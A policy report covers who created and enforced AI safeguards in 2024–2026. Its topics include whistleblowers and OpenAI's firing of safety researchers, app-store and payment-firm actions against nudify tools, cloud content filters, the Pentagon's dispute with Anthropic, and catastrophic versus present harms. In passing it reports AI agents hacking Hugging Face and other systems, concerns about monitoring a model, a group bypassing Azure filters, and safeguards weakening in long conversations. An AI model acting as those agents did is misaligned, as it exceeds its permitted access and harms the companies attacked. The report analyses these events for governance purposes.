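Employees often know about a danger first, and companies have ways to keep them quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, which put at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. The news site Vox revealed the terms on May 17, and within about a week OpenAI told former staff that it would release them from the promise and let them keep their equity. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, attribute the reversal to media coverage and note that the law offered little protection. Altman apologized and said he hadn't known about the threat to equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity.

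In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop agreements that barred criticism of the company over risks, create an anonymous way to report risks, and not retaliate against people who went public when other channels had failed. Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report lawbreaking, and the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal. SB 53 later required large developers to have an anonymous channel, though it gives few employees special protection. The letter was probably one source of that requirement. As of August 2026, Congress had not passed a law on AI whistleblowers, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

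Staff pressure doesn't always favor caution. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. No safety petition at the company has drawn nearly as many employees.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired safety team members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

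The two sides disagree about why the three were fired. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation found the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, as Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it hasn't published details.

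Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking to a news site concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They also worried that the company would use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access.

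There isn't enough public evidence to settle this. Careless handling of secrets is a legitimate reason to fire someone, and OpenAI may have good reasons for not publishing personnel files. But it has asked people to trust its conclusion about three employees who dealt with a very embarrassing incident. The fear about auditors had not come true by October 22, when METR and Redwood Research announced finding more holes in OpenAI's systems. The effect on the remaining staff is harder to observe, because nobody can count the concerns they decide not to raise.

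At the end of the month, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is true of most of what happens inside a laboratory, but not of every incident, since outside researchers found the agents on the German wiki before OpenAI disclosed them.

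### Letters that changed little

The March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause had no effect on training. One signatory, Elon Musk, was founding xAI at about the same time. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It was easy for them to sign because it committed them to no action. The October 2025 statement against superintelligence called for a ban until there was scientific consensus and public support, but no government adopted one.

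These letters publicized a risk but imposed no penalty for ignoring it. OpenAI did pause some of its training in 2026, but only after its agents had hacked another company.

One resignation may have done more than the letters. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that an Anthropic researcher's public resignation over existential risk went viral that month, and that Dario Amodei then published an essay urging the industry to slow down. This sequence is only weak evidence that the resignation prompted the essay, because companies were also disclosing new hacks at the time. Lawmakers were harder to persuade, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

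The coding rule gives these entries for the measures that did result.

| Safeguard | Roles | Highest level | Harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's parental controls | Trigger for the timing: Raine lawsuit and its coverage. Adopter and implementer: OpenAI | Working control | Present | In force, since extended |
| SB 243 | Adopters: California legislature, Newsom. Implementers: chatbot companies. Enforcers: injured users, through the courts | Enforceable duty | Present | In force |
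| Character.AI's ban for minors | Triggers: press reports, regulators' questions. Probable trigger: Garcia lawsuit. Adopter and implementer: Character.AI | Working control | Present | In force, but a buyer could reverse it |
| Take It Down Act | Triggers: victims and their families. Adopters: Congress, Trump. Implementers: platforms. Enforcers: FTC, federal prosecutors | Enforceable duty | Present | In force |
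| Limits on Grok's image tool | Probable triggers: press reports, regulators. Adopter and implementer: xAI | Working control | Present | Unknown |
| City bans on facial recognition | Adopters and implementers: city governments. Enforcers: courts | Enforceable duty | Present | Mostly in force, loosened in New Orleans |
| Facial recognition withdrawals | Probable triggers: researchers, the 2020 protests. Adopters and implementers: IBM, Amazon, Microsoft | Working control | Present | Amazon's and Microsoft's last known to be in force, IBM's partly rolled back |
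| Release from OpenAI's non-disparagement terms | Triggers: Kokotajlo, Vox. Adopter and implementer: OpenAI | Internal procedure | Both | In force |

### Whether someone has to get hurt first

The problem with relying on this route is that someone has to be harmed first. Teenagers got better protection only after Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer died and their parents were willing to describe their deaths in public. When a harm is spread thinly over many people, as when a hiring program rejects slightly too many older applicants, those affected may never find out and so never sue. It would also be absurd to wait for victims before guarding against an engineered pandemic.

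Few other routes have brought changes as quickly as lawsuits, campaigns, staff and the press. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms in about a week, xAI restricted Grok in about two weeks, and parents got their controls in five weeks. The AI Act's fines for general-purpose models took more than two years. Speed matters a lot when a product already has hundreds of millions of users.

The objection is also slightly too broad. *Gender Shades* used photos of politicians, none of whom had come to any harm, and still led three companies to change their software. The Hugging Face hack injured nobody but contributed to a pause in training. A convincing demonstration can sometimes bring about change without a victim, provided that it identifies a company and a specific failure. Outsiders can test a public chatbot in this way for the price of a subscription, but for models still in training they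 depend on employees, who now have three more reasons to stay quiet.

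## What cloud firms, app stores, insurers and large buyers required

An AI developer may rent computing from Microsoft, distribute its app through Apple and collect payments through a card processor. Each of these firms deals with thousands of developers and can apply a single rule to all of them.

These firms set rules through contract terms, default settings, reviews before a product goes on sale, and removal afterward. Contract terms can pass from one company to the next. In July 2025 Stability AI, which develops the image model Stable Diffusion, changed its use policy to ban sexually explicit images. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it would therefore remove Stability's core models from its image generator.

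### Filters on cloud services

Many companies build AI products on a model they rent through a cloud service. On Microsoft's Azure, OpenAI's models come with a filter that checks prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It blocks anything of medium or high severity by default, according to Open Exam Prep's *Content Filtering in Azure OpenAI Service*, a study guide. Customers have to apply for looser filtering, as Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* explains.

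Google has loosened its default safety filters. Google's *Understand and use safety settings*, an older guide, describes filters that blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because of "the model's inherent safety". Newer models may refuse enough bad requests on their own to make the filters unnecessary, but the guide gives no test results to support this. Customers can't turn off the built-in protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*.

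Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several developers through its Bedrock service. Its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says the service may scan for abuse automatically and customers are responsible for what they generate. Customers must also follow each developer's use policy. AWS warns public agencies that these policies may restrict the use of models for policing, surveillance and facial recognition, and that only some restrictions have an approval process for exceptions.

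### Who the customers are

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud firms verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, and the reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 order. Trump removed the basis for the reporting duty when he rescinded Biden's order, and the department doesn't appear to have finalized any part of the rule. The chip export rule of November 2026 gives data centers a reason to check who owns their customers, but not to check what those customers are building.

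Identity checks wouldn't have stopped the abusers in one well-documented Microsoft case, because they used other people's accounts. A group Microsoft calls Storm-2139 found customers' login credentials exposed online, bypassed the filters and resold access to people who made sexual images of celebrities. teiss, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Microsoft discovered this in July 2024 and revoked the group's access.

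Microsoft sued ten unidentified people that December, and a court order let it seize a website the group depended on. Microsoft didn't need a court to cut off their access. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and says that group members started blaming one another. Microsoft has an interest in presenting the lawsuit as a deterrent, and people in those countries may never appear before an American judge.

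### App stores and fake nudes

Apple and Google review apps before selling them, and both prohibit "nudify" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. Three 2026 investigations by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, tested how well the companies enforce this ban: *Broken Promises*, *Dangerous by Design* and *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids*. The investigators used AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) describes a legal demand in July, and *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) covers a network that other researchers found.

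| 2026 | Finding or demand | Response |
|---|---|---|
| January | 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's could undress women | Google removed 31, Apple 27 or 28 |
| April | About 40 percent of the top results for terms such as "nudify" could undress women | Apple removed 15, Google seven |
| July | San Francisco's city attorney sent letters about 13 apps | Apple removed three |
| October | Test accounts for a 13-year-old could get 135 such apps | Google suspended some, Apple tightened its rules |
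| November | A network of more than 400 apps and websites hid undressing tools behind ordinary features | Apple removed 19 |

The removal figures for July and November come from InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026) and AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). The investigators searched differently each time, so the counts can't show whether the problem grew. The stores removed many apps only after someone gave them a list. In April the stores were running ads for some of these apps.

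The investigations also led to changes in a few products. When the Tech Transparency Project asked for comment in January, before publishing its first report, the developer of the clothing app AI Dress Up said it had strengthened its image checks. By April two other apps, DreamFace and RemakeFace, no longer produced nudes in tests, though they still put women in bikinis.

Age ratings worked badly because both stores base them on what developers say about their own apps. Two of the October accounts had parental controls that allowed only apps rated suitable for 13-year-olds. They still downloaded 24 nudify apps from Apple and 51 from Google, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026). Three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked Apple for comment, the company explicitly banned apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened its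 rule on hidden features. The tighter rule matters for apps like those in the November network, which revealed their real purpose only after installation.

Neither store removed Grok or X in January 2026, although three senators and several campaign groups had asked them to. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple told the senators in a letter that it had found both apps in breach of its rules and demanded a plan for moderating content. Apple rejected xAI's first fix. It then accepted a new version of X but rejected Grok again, warning that it could remove the app, before approving a later version of Grok.

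Apple was defending itself to critics, but its account is specific and fits xAI's series of changes that month, so Apple was probably another trigger for the limits on Grok's image tool. By April, Grok's own app refused to undress women in the Tech Transparency Project's tests. But Apple had not got xAI to fix the model it supplied to other developers, and another app in Apple's store that used Grok to generate images still produced a topless picture.

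### How payment firms changed Civitai

Civitai hosted more than 34,000 models labeled as depicting a celebrity, with almost 15 million downloads, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025). Most are small add-ons that teach an image generator to reproduce one person's face. People often used them to make pornography without that person's consent.

On May 20, 2025, Civitai announced that its card processor would stop serving it on May 23. The processor left a day early, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). Civitai then banned all models and images of real people, even harmless ones. *Policy Update* (2025) called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". This is close to what Collier calls smoking-gun evidence that payment companies caused the ban, though 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major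 Blow* reports that the site also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, probably including many without the celebrity label. Users had saved copies, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face under names like "Test model". A separate website helped people find them. The ban still made the models less convenient to use. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) quotes users who preferred Civitai to Hugging Face because they could see at a glance what each model did.

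An earlier attempt through Civitai's computing supplier, OctoML, had less effect. In 2023, Civitai and OctoML restricted sexual images after an investigation by 404 Media. Civitai soon told users that it had found a possible replacement for OctoML and that such images "could be back as soon as tomorrow". A payment firm's refusal is much harder to get around, because websites can choose among many computing suppliers but almost every card payment goes through a few networks.

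### Questionnaires, certificates and insurance

Before a bank or hospital buys an AI product, its security staff usually send the seller a long questionnaire. They ask where the seller stores data, whether it trains models on customers' data, how it tests for jailbreaks and how quickly it reports a breach. The seller writes its own answers, and the buyer often can't check them.

Business customers have changed at least one important default. In March 2023, OpenAI stopped training on data that developers sent through its API unless they opted in, and said it was responding to their feedback. Ordinary ChatGPT users had to opt out. The business customers wanted their own secrets protected, which doesn't help people outside the contract, and a customer such as a bank has little reason to ask whether a model could help someone make a virus.

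Some buyers also ask for certification under ISO 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. To get a certificate, a company must assign responsibility for AI, assess the risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct any failures. An outside certifier checks this and comes back every year. The internal audits are useful, since most frontier safety frameworks scored zero in that area. But the certifier assesses how a company manages AI, and the standard doesn't require a model to pass any particular safety test. Anthropic got its certificate in January 2025, well before the hacks by its agents. There seems to be no public example of a certifier making a developer change a frontier model.

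Insurers have mostly tried to avoid AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered optional clauses from January 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for some of its policies. A company without coverage has to pay any damages itself, which gives it a reason to be careful. But a blanket exclusion treats careful and careless companies alike, whereas a fire insurer may charge less for a building with sprinklers.

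In 2025, Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering coverage against the failure of AI tools it had assessed. This approach could eventually reward safer products, but there is little public evidence so far that either kind of policy has changed a product.

### Federal purchasing rules

The US government can set conditions as a customer without a new law from Congress. In a March 2024 memorandum, the White House budget office told agencies to test and monitor AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and to stop using systems that didn't meet its minimum standards by that December. A second memorandum, in October, covered contracts with AI suppliers.

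The Trump administration replaced both memoranda in April 2025. It kept the requirements for testing, impact assessments and human oversight of "high-impact" AI but gave agencies another year to comply. It also told agencies to prefer American products and not to let suppliers train commercial AI on non-public government data without permission. In December 2025 it added contract terms requiring language models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. These terms have more to do with politics than with preventing harm.

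There is little evidence that these memoranda changed products. One of the Biden administration's main examples was that air travelers could refuse a face scan without losing their place in line, but airport security already allowed that. The rules certainly produced more documents and may have produced better testing inside agencies.

### A buyer that wanted fewer restrictions

The Pentagon used its purchasing power to try to remove limits on AI. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology from the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept similar terms, and Anthropic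 refused. In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

The Pentagon argued that the law and military commanders, not the supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a tool. It also argued that Anthropic's continuing influence over its models was a security risk. Amodei replied that current AI wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The security argument has some merit, because a supplier can change a model's behavior during an operation by updating it. But other AI suppliers can do that too, so the argument doesn't fully explain why the Pentagon excluded the company that had just refused its terms. The Pentagon could reply that only Anthropic had shown it would put its own limits first.

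In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Because the two designations are separate, that ruling didn't reverse the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. An appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion on September 25 by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's security concerns.

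Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

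Anthropic kept its restrictions, but they no longer limit the Pentagon, which has stopped buying from it. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within a day or so of Anthropic's deadline. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the contract still ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human control. A supplier's refusal therefore limits a buyer only if competing suppliers insist on similar terms.

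These are the entries under the coding rule. A contract term counts as an enforceable duty if the other party can punish a breach.

| Safeguard | Roles | Highest level | Harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure's default filters | Adopter and implementer: Microsoft | Working control | Present | In force |
| Gemini's adjustable filters | Adopter and implementer: Google | Working control | Present | Rolled back to off by default |
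| App store bans on nudify apps | Triggers for many removals: Tech Transparency Project, journalists. Adopters and enforcers: Apple, Google. Implementers: app developers | Enforceable duty | Present | In force, poorly enforced |
| Civitai's ban on models of real people | Trigger: payment firms. Adopter and implementer: Civitai | Working control | Present | Last known to be in force |
| OpenAI's limit on training with developers' data | Trigger: business customers. Adopter and implementer: OpenAI | Working control | Present | In force |
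| ISO 42001 certification | Originator: standards body. Adopters and implementers: AI companies. Enforcers: certifiers | Internal procedure | Both | In force |
| Federal purchasing rules | Adopters: Biden and Trump administrations. Implementers: agencies, suppliers. Enforcers: agencies | Enforceable duty | Both | In force, revised in 2025 |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Originator, adopter and enforcer: Anthropic. Implementers: government customers | Enforceable duty | Both | In force, but not at the Pentagon |

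### Who checks the gatekeepers

Google removed 31 apps within hours of a journalist's inquiry, and Civitai changed its rules within days of losing its payment processor, both faster than any legislature works. But Google also turned off its default filters without asking anyone, and Apple threatened xAI in secret, so the public couldn't tell at the time whether Apple was enforcing its rules.

Enforcement is also uneven. 404 Media found that the payment company Stripe banned sex workers while serving AI sites that people used to make sexual images without consent. Senator Wyden's office contrasted the app stores' tolerance of Grok with their quick removal of apps for reporting where immigration agents were. Apple removed one of those apps at the Justice Department's request, which suggests that officials can use a private app store to restrict something no law prohibits. Payment firms have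 also put pressure on Itch.io, a store for independent games, and 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* quotes a warning about the damage to "arts and communication".

Apple and Google also have a financial conflict of interest, because they take up to 30 percent of what users spend inside apps. The nudify apps in the January investigation had earned $117 million.

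Laws can make the gatekeepers more accountable. The EU's Digital Services Act requires app stores to give developers reasons for a removal and a way to appeal, though it doesn't cover card processors. San Francisco's letters to Apple and Google rely on a California law against knowingly helping to create sexual deepfakes. They gave the companies 28 days to respond and warned of civil penalties, which the companies could have to pay for failing to enforce their own app store rules.

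## Who covered catastrophic risks and who covered present harms

In general, developers, evaluation nonprofits and safety institutes worked mostly on catastrophic risks, while courts, attorneys general, privacy regulators and most state legislatures worked mostly on present harms. One would expect this division because the first group can test unreleased models and the second hears from people who have been hurt. Developers did more about present harms than this would predict, usually because someone pushed them.

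### Sorting the cases

Measures on cyber misuse and child safety could each be classed under catastrophic risks or present harms. This report classifies them by the harm their makers wanted to prevent. A cyber measure falls under catastrophic risks if it concerns models that can break into many well-protected systems, and under present harms if it concerns ordinary crime such as phishing. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and abuses, draws a similar boundary, with one category for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm and another for fraud and scams. Child safety counts as a present harm even when a child dies, because such deaths are already happening in separate incidents.

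Of the 55 safeguards coded so far, 18 address only catastrophic risk, 22 only present harm, and 15 both.

| Highest level | Catastrophic | Present | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable duty | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| Working control | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Internal procedure | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Published statement | 1 | 0 | 3 |

These cases are well documented but not a random sample, and dividing the laws differently would change the numbers. Still, present-harm safeguards were more often enforceable. Four of the seven catastrophic-risk duties also do little to bind developers today. The Trump administration dropped two, New York's law has not taken effect, and the chip controls are mainly about rivalry with China. The other three, all in SB 53, are duties to publish a framework, report incidents and summarize internal use.

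The next table sorts the main cases by actor.

| Actor | Usual role | Catastrophic risk | Present harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Adopter, implementer | Anthropic's bioweapons filter, OpenAI's training pauses (working controls) | ChatGPT's parental controls, Character.AI's ban for minors (working controls) |
| Researchers, evaluation nonprofits | Originator | Safety frameworks (now an enforceable duty) | Cleaning of LAION-5B (working control) |
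| Safety institutes | Implementer, trigger | Tests before release (internal procedure) | Some fixes after tests (working control) |
| US presidents and departments | Adopter | Biden's reporting duty, chip controls (enforceable duties) | Federal purchasing rules, which cover both (enforceable duty) |
| Congress | Adopter | None | Take It Down Act (enforceable duty) |
| State legislatures | Adopter | SB 53, RAISE Act (enforceable duties) | SB 243 (enforceable duty) |
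| EU institutions | Adopter, enforcer | AI Act duties for general-purpose models (enforceable duty) | The same duties |
| Chinese regulators | Adopter, enforcer | None with a pass mark | Security assessment, content labels (enforceable duties) |
| Privacy and consumer regulators, attorneys general, courts | Trigger, enforcer | Power to enforce SB 53, investigations of the 2026 hacks | ChatGPT's changes in Italy, limits on Clearview (enforceable duties) |
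| Families, campaigners, staff, press | Trigger | Release from OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, which covers both (internal procedure) | Limits on Grok's image tool (working control) |
| Platforms and buyers | Adopter, trigger | ISO 42001, which covers both (internal procedure) | App store bans on nudify apps (enforceable duty) |

Anthropic and OpenAI adopted all five working controls aimed only at catastrophic risk. Each followed a test result or something one of the company's own models had done. Their present-harm controls, and those of other developers, more often followed a lawsuit, a regulator's order or bad press. Exceptions include GPT-2's staged release and Microsoft's default filters. But parental controls are weak evidence that companies protect children without outside pressure.

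SB 53 and the RAISE Act address catastrophic risks, although state legislators usually deal with present harms. Legislators could write these laws partly because METR and AI companies had already worked out what a safety framework should contain.

The EU covers both catastrophic risks and present harms in one law. According to CSIS, current American frontier bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. A model that helped someone manipulate millions of voters could therefore pose a systemic risk under the EU's law without meeting any of the American bills' definitions of a catastrophe.

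### What state legislatures passed

MultiState.ai, which tracks state bills, reports in *2025 State of State AI Policy* that states enacted 144 AI laws in 2025 out of 1,208 bills. Only two of the 144, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, were safety laws for frontier models. It sorts the rest, along with those two, into four groups:

- 67 restrict deepfakes, mostly by punishing people who make or share them
- 28 impose duties on private developers or users of AI
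- 27 impose no duties, and do things like set up a study group
- 22 cover only the government's own use of AI

The groups add up to exactly 144, so the 67 may include restrictions on other kinds of conduct.

Other researchers get different totals. Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, in *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, counted 159 laws, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 150. Stanford includes only laws that contain the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it probably misses some that refer to "synthetic media". Counts by subject differ even more. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026) found 64 bills introduced on biometrics and deepfakes, which is fewer than the number of deepfake laws MultiState.ai says states passed. All these counts also give a minor law the same weight as SB 53. Still, frontier safety would be a minor subject of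 state law under any reasonable count.

The same was true in the first half of 2026. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new AI laws by July 1. Six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed the 14 laws on companion chatbots. Only the Illinois legislature had passed a full frontier safety bill. Connecticut adopted just the whistleblower protection. The count ends too early to include California's two auditing laws.

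Federal pressure may explain part of the gap. President Trump threatened state AI laws in a December 2025 order but exempted those on child safety. Brennen suggests that the exemption made these laws feel safer to pass, though legislators would probably have taken up chatbots anyway.

### What incident databases can show

Incident databases show whether safeguards match reported harms. Volunteers and editors build the AI Incident Database mainly from news stories. According to Stanford HAI, it recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Stanford HAI warns that the database overrepresents English-language media and highly visible cases. The OECD runs a larger, automated monitor and notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so some of the increase may reflect more coverage of AI.

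Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026:

| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political influence | 25 |
| Errors in legal, news and official documents | 19 |
| Robots and self-driving vehicles | 18 |
| Sexual images | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, delusions or violence | 11 |
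| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Government power and civil rights | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

Atherton, who edits the database, cautions against reading these numbers as rates. The political group is large partly because Atherton searched for older cases in Kosovo.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort the whole database. In an earlier version, people misusing AI accounted for 35 percent of all incidents and 57 percent of those in 2025. Most of that misuse fell into the category of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which also includes sexual deepfakes. The sorting is approximate. When two experts independently rated ten incidents for the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), their agreement on the severity of harm was only "fair".

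The clearest mismatch is fraud, which is the largest group in Atherton's list but the target of hardly any of the 22 present-harm safeguards. The nearest examples are GPT-2's staged release and the FTC's canceled settlement with Rytr. A likely reason, according to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), is that victims often can't identify a developer to sue. More than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer, because reports of a scam often name the platform that carried it but not the tool that made it.

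The databases are much less useful for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face before the model's release, but only 2 percent of the incidents in the MIT tracker happened at that stage. News reports can't show how often a model almost escaped during testing, and the databases would count an engineered pandemic as a single entry.

### How companies score on each kind of harm

The Future of Life Institute grades companies separately on several kinds of safety work. "Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous abilities. "Current harms" includes safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks and responses to incidents. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling far more advanced AI.

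| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D- | F |
| xAI | D- | F | F |
| Z.ai | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Four of the five American companies, all but Anthropic, did better on testing for dangerous abilities than on current harms. All three Chinese companies did better on current harms. The institute attributes Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings largely to Chinese regulation, which fits the priorities of China's security assessment.

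Developers do more about catastrophic risk than anyone else, but the institute's reviewers still consider their efforts entirely inadequate. The existential safety grades are therefore a reason for caution about saying that developers "cover" this risk. The institute exists to reduce large-scale risks, so its reviewers may hold companies to a higher standard on existential safety. Its current harms grade also includes military use, which some people would categorize differently.

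The essay *Most AI governance doesn't govern* made a broader comparison, scoring 21 laws, policies and other instruments against 29 types of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for rules with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Company policies had the strongest coverage of frontier risks, while economic and social risks got almost no coverage. The scores are one writer's judgments, but they match the coding above on where frontier safeguards come from.

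### Why the work divides this way

People can usually sue only over an injury of their own. Adam Raine's parents could sue OpenAI over their son's death, and people whose faces Clearview AI had collected could sue that company, but nobody can sue over a pandemic that hasn't happened. Consumer regulators face a similar limit.

Voters also respond more to harms with identifiable victims. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of political messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The test came before the hacks of 2026, which may have changed some people's views.

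Public concern alone isn't enough to produce safeguards, though. As an issue, jobs did as well as children in that test, yet almost none of the safeguards in the record protect jobs. A company can add parental controls to a chatbot within weeks, but no comparable feature stops an employer from replacing staff with AI. Legislators may also see job losses as a matter for tax or welfare policy.

Severe-risk testing requires access to an unreleased model and people who understand virology or hacking, and few organizations outside AI companies have both. Legislators therefore depend on a small group for advice, and much of that group works in the industry. Stanford HAI found that industry's share of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 13 percent in 2017–2018 to 37 percent in the Congress that began in 2025, while academia's fell from 26 to 15 percent.

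### Whether one worry crowds out the other

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the discrimination, fraud and abuse that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits, then said how worried they were about different risks.

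The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more in every case. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study to support the broader claim that concern about one AI problem usually goes along with concern about others.

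The experiments are good evidence against the claim about public opinion, but they provide much less evidence about money and staff. A person can worry about two harms at once, whereas an agency has to divide its inspectors' limited time between them. The British government did choose between harms when it said its institute would not focus on bias, although it might have dropped the subject even if nobody had been worried about catastrophe.

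Legislatures seem better able to address both catastrophic risks and present harms. California and New York passed the first two frontier safety laws in 2025, and according to Brennen, the same two states passed companion chatbot laws that year. Governor Newsom signed California's frontier law (SB 53) and its chatbot law (SB 243) two weeks apart. This overlap is hard to reconcile with the idea that work on catastrophic risk leaves no time for children's safety, though it doesn't prove that one law helped the other, since California passes more AI laws than any other state.

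### Tools that could serve both

Competition for staff matters less if the same tools work for both kinds of harm. Many of the nine frontier frameworks CSIS compared include incident reports, and most protect whistleblowers. An employee who can safely report that a company hid weapons test results could use the same channel to report that it ignored warnings about suicidal teenagers.

Incident reports can also reveal flaws that matter for both present harms and catastrophic risks. After Adam Raine's death, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The same flaw might let someone get help with a weapon by asking persistently.

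Legislators have kept incident reporting and whistleblower protections narrow. Booth points out that California and the EU require reports only of the most serious incidents, so most scams and harmful chatbot conversations never reach the authorities that way. SB 53's special whistleblower protection is similarly limited. Lowering the reporting threshold would help with both kinds of harm, but small offices would have many more reports to read.

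Audits are harder to share between work on catastrophic risks and work on present harms. An auditor can check whether any company followed its own procedures, but someone who can judge whether a model would help make a virus may know nothing about bias in hiring software.

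## Which safeguards lasted and which were rolled back

President Biden's reporting duty for AI developers lasted less than fifteen months, while Amazon has kept its limit on police use of facial recognition since 2020. One way to compare whole groups of safeguards is to divide the number of rollbacks by the total time the safeguards were in force:

rollback rate = rollbacks ÷ total years in force

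Twelve measures observed for two years each add up to 24 years of observation. If three of the measures are rolled back, the rate is 3 ÷ 24, or 0.125 rollbacks per measure per year.

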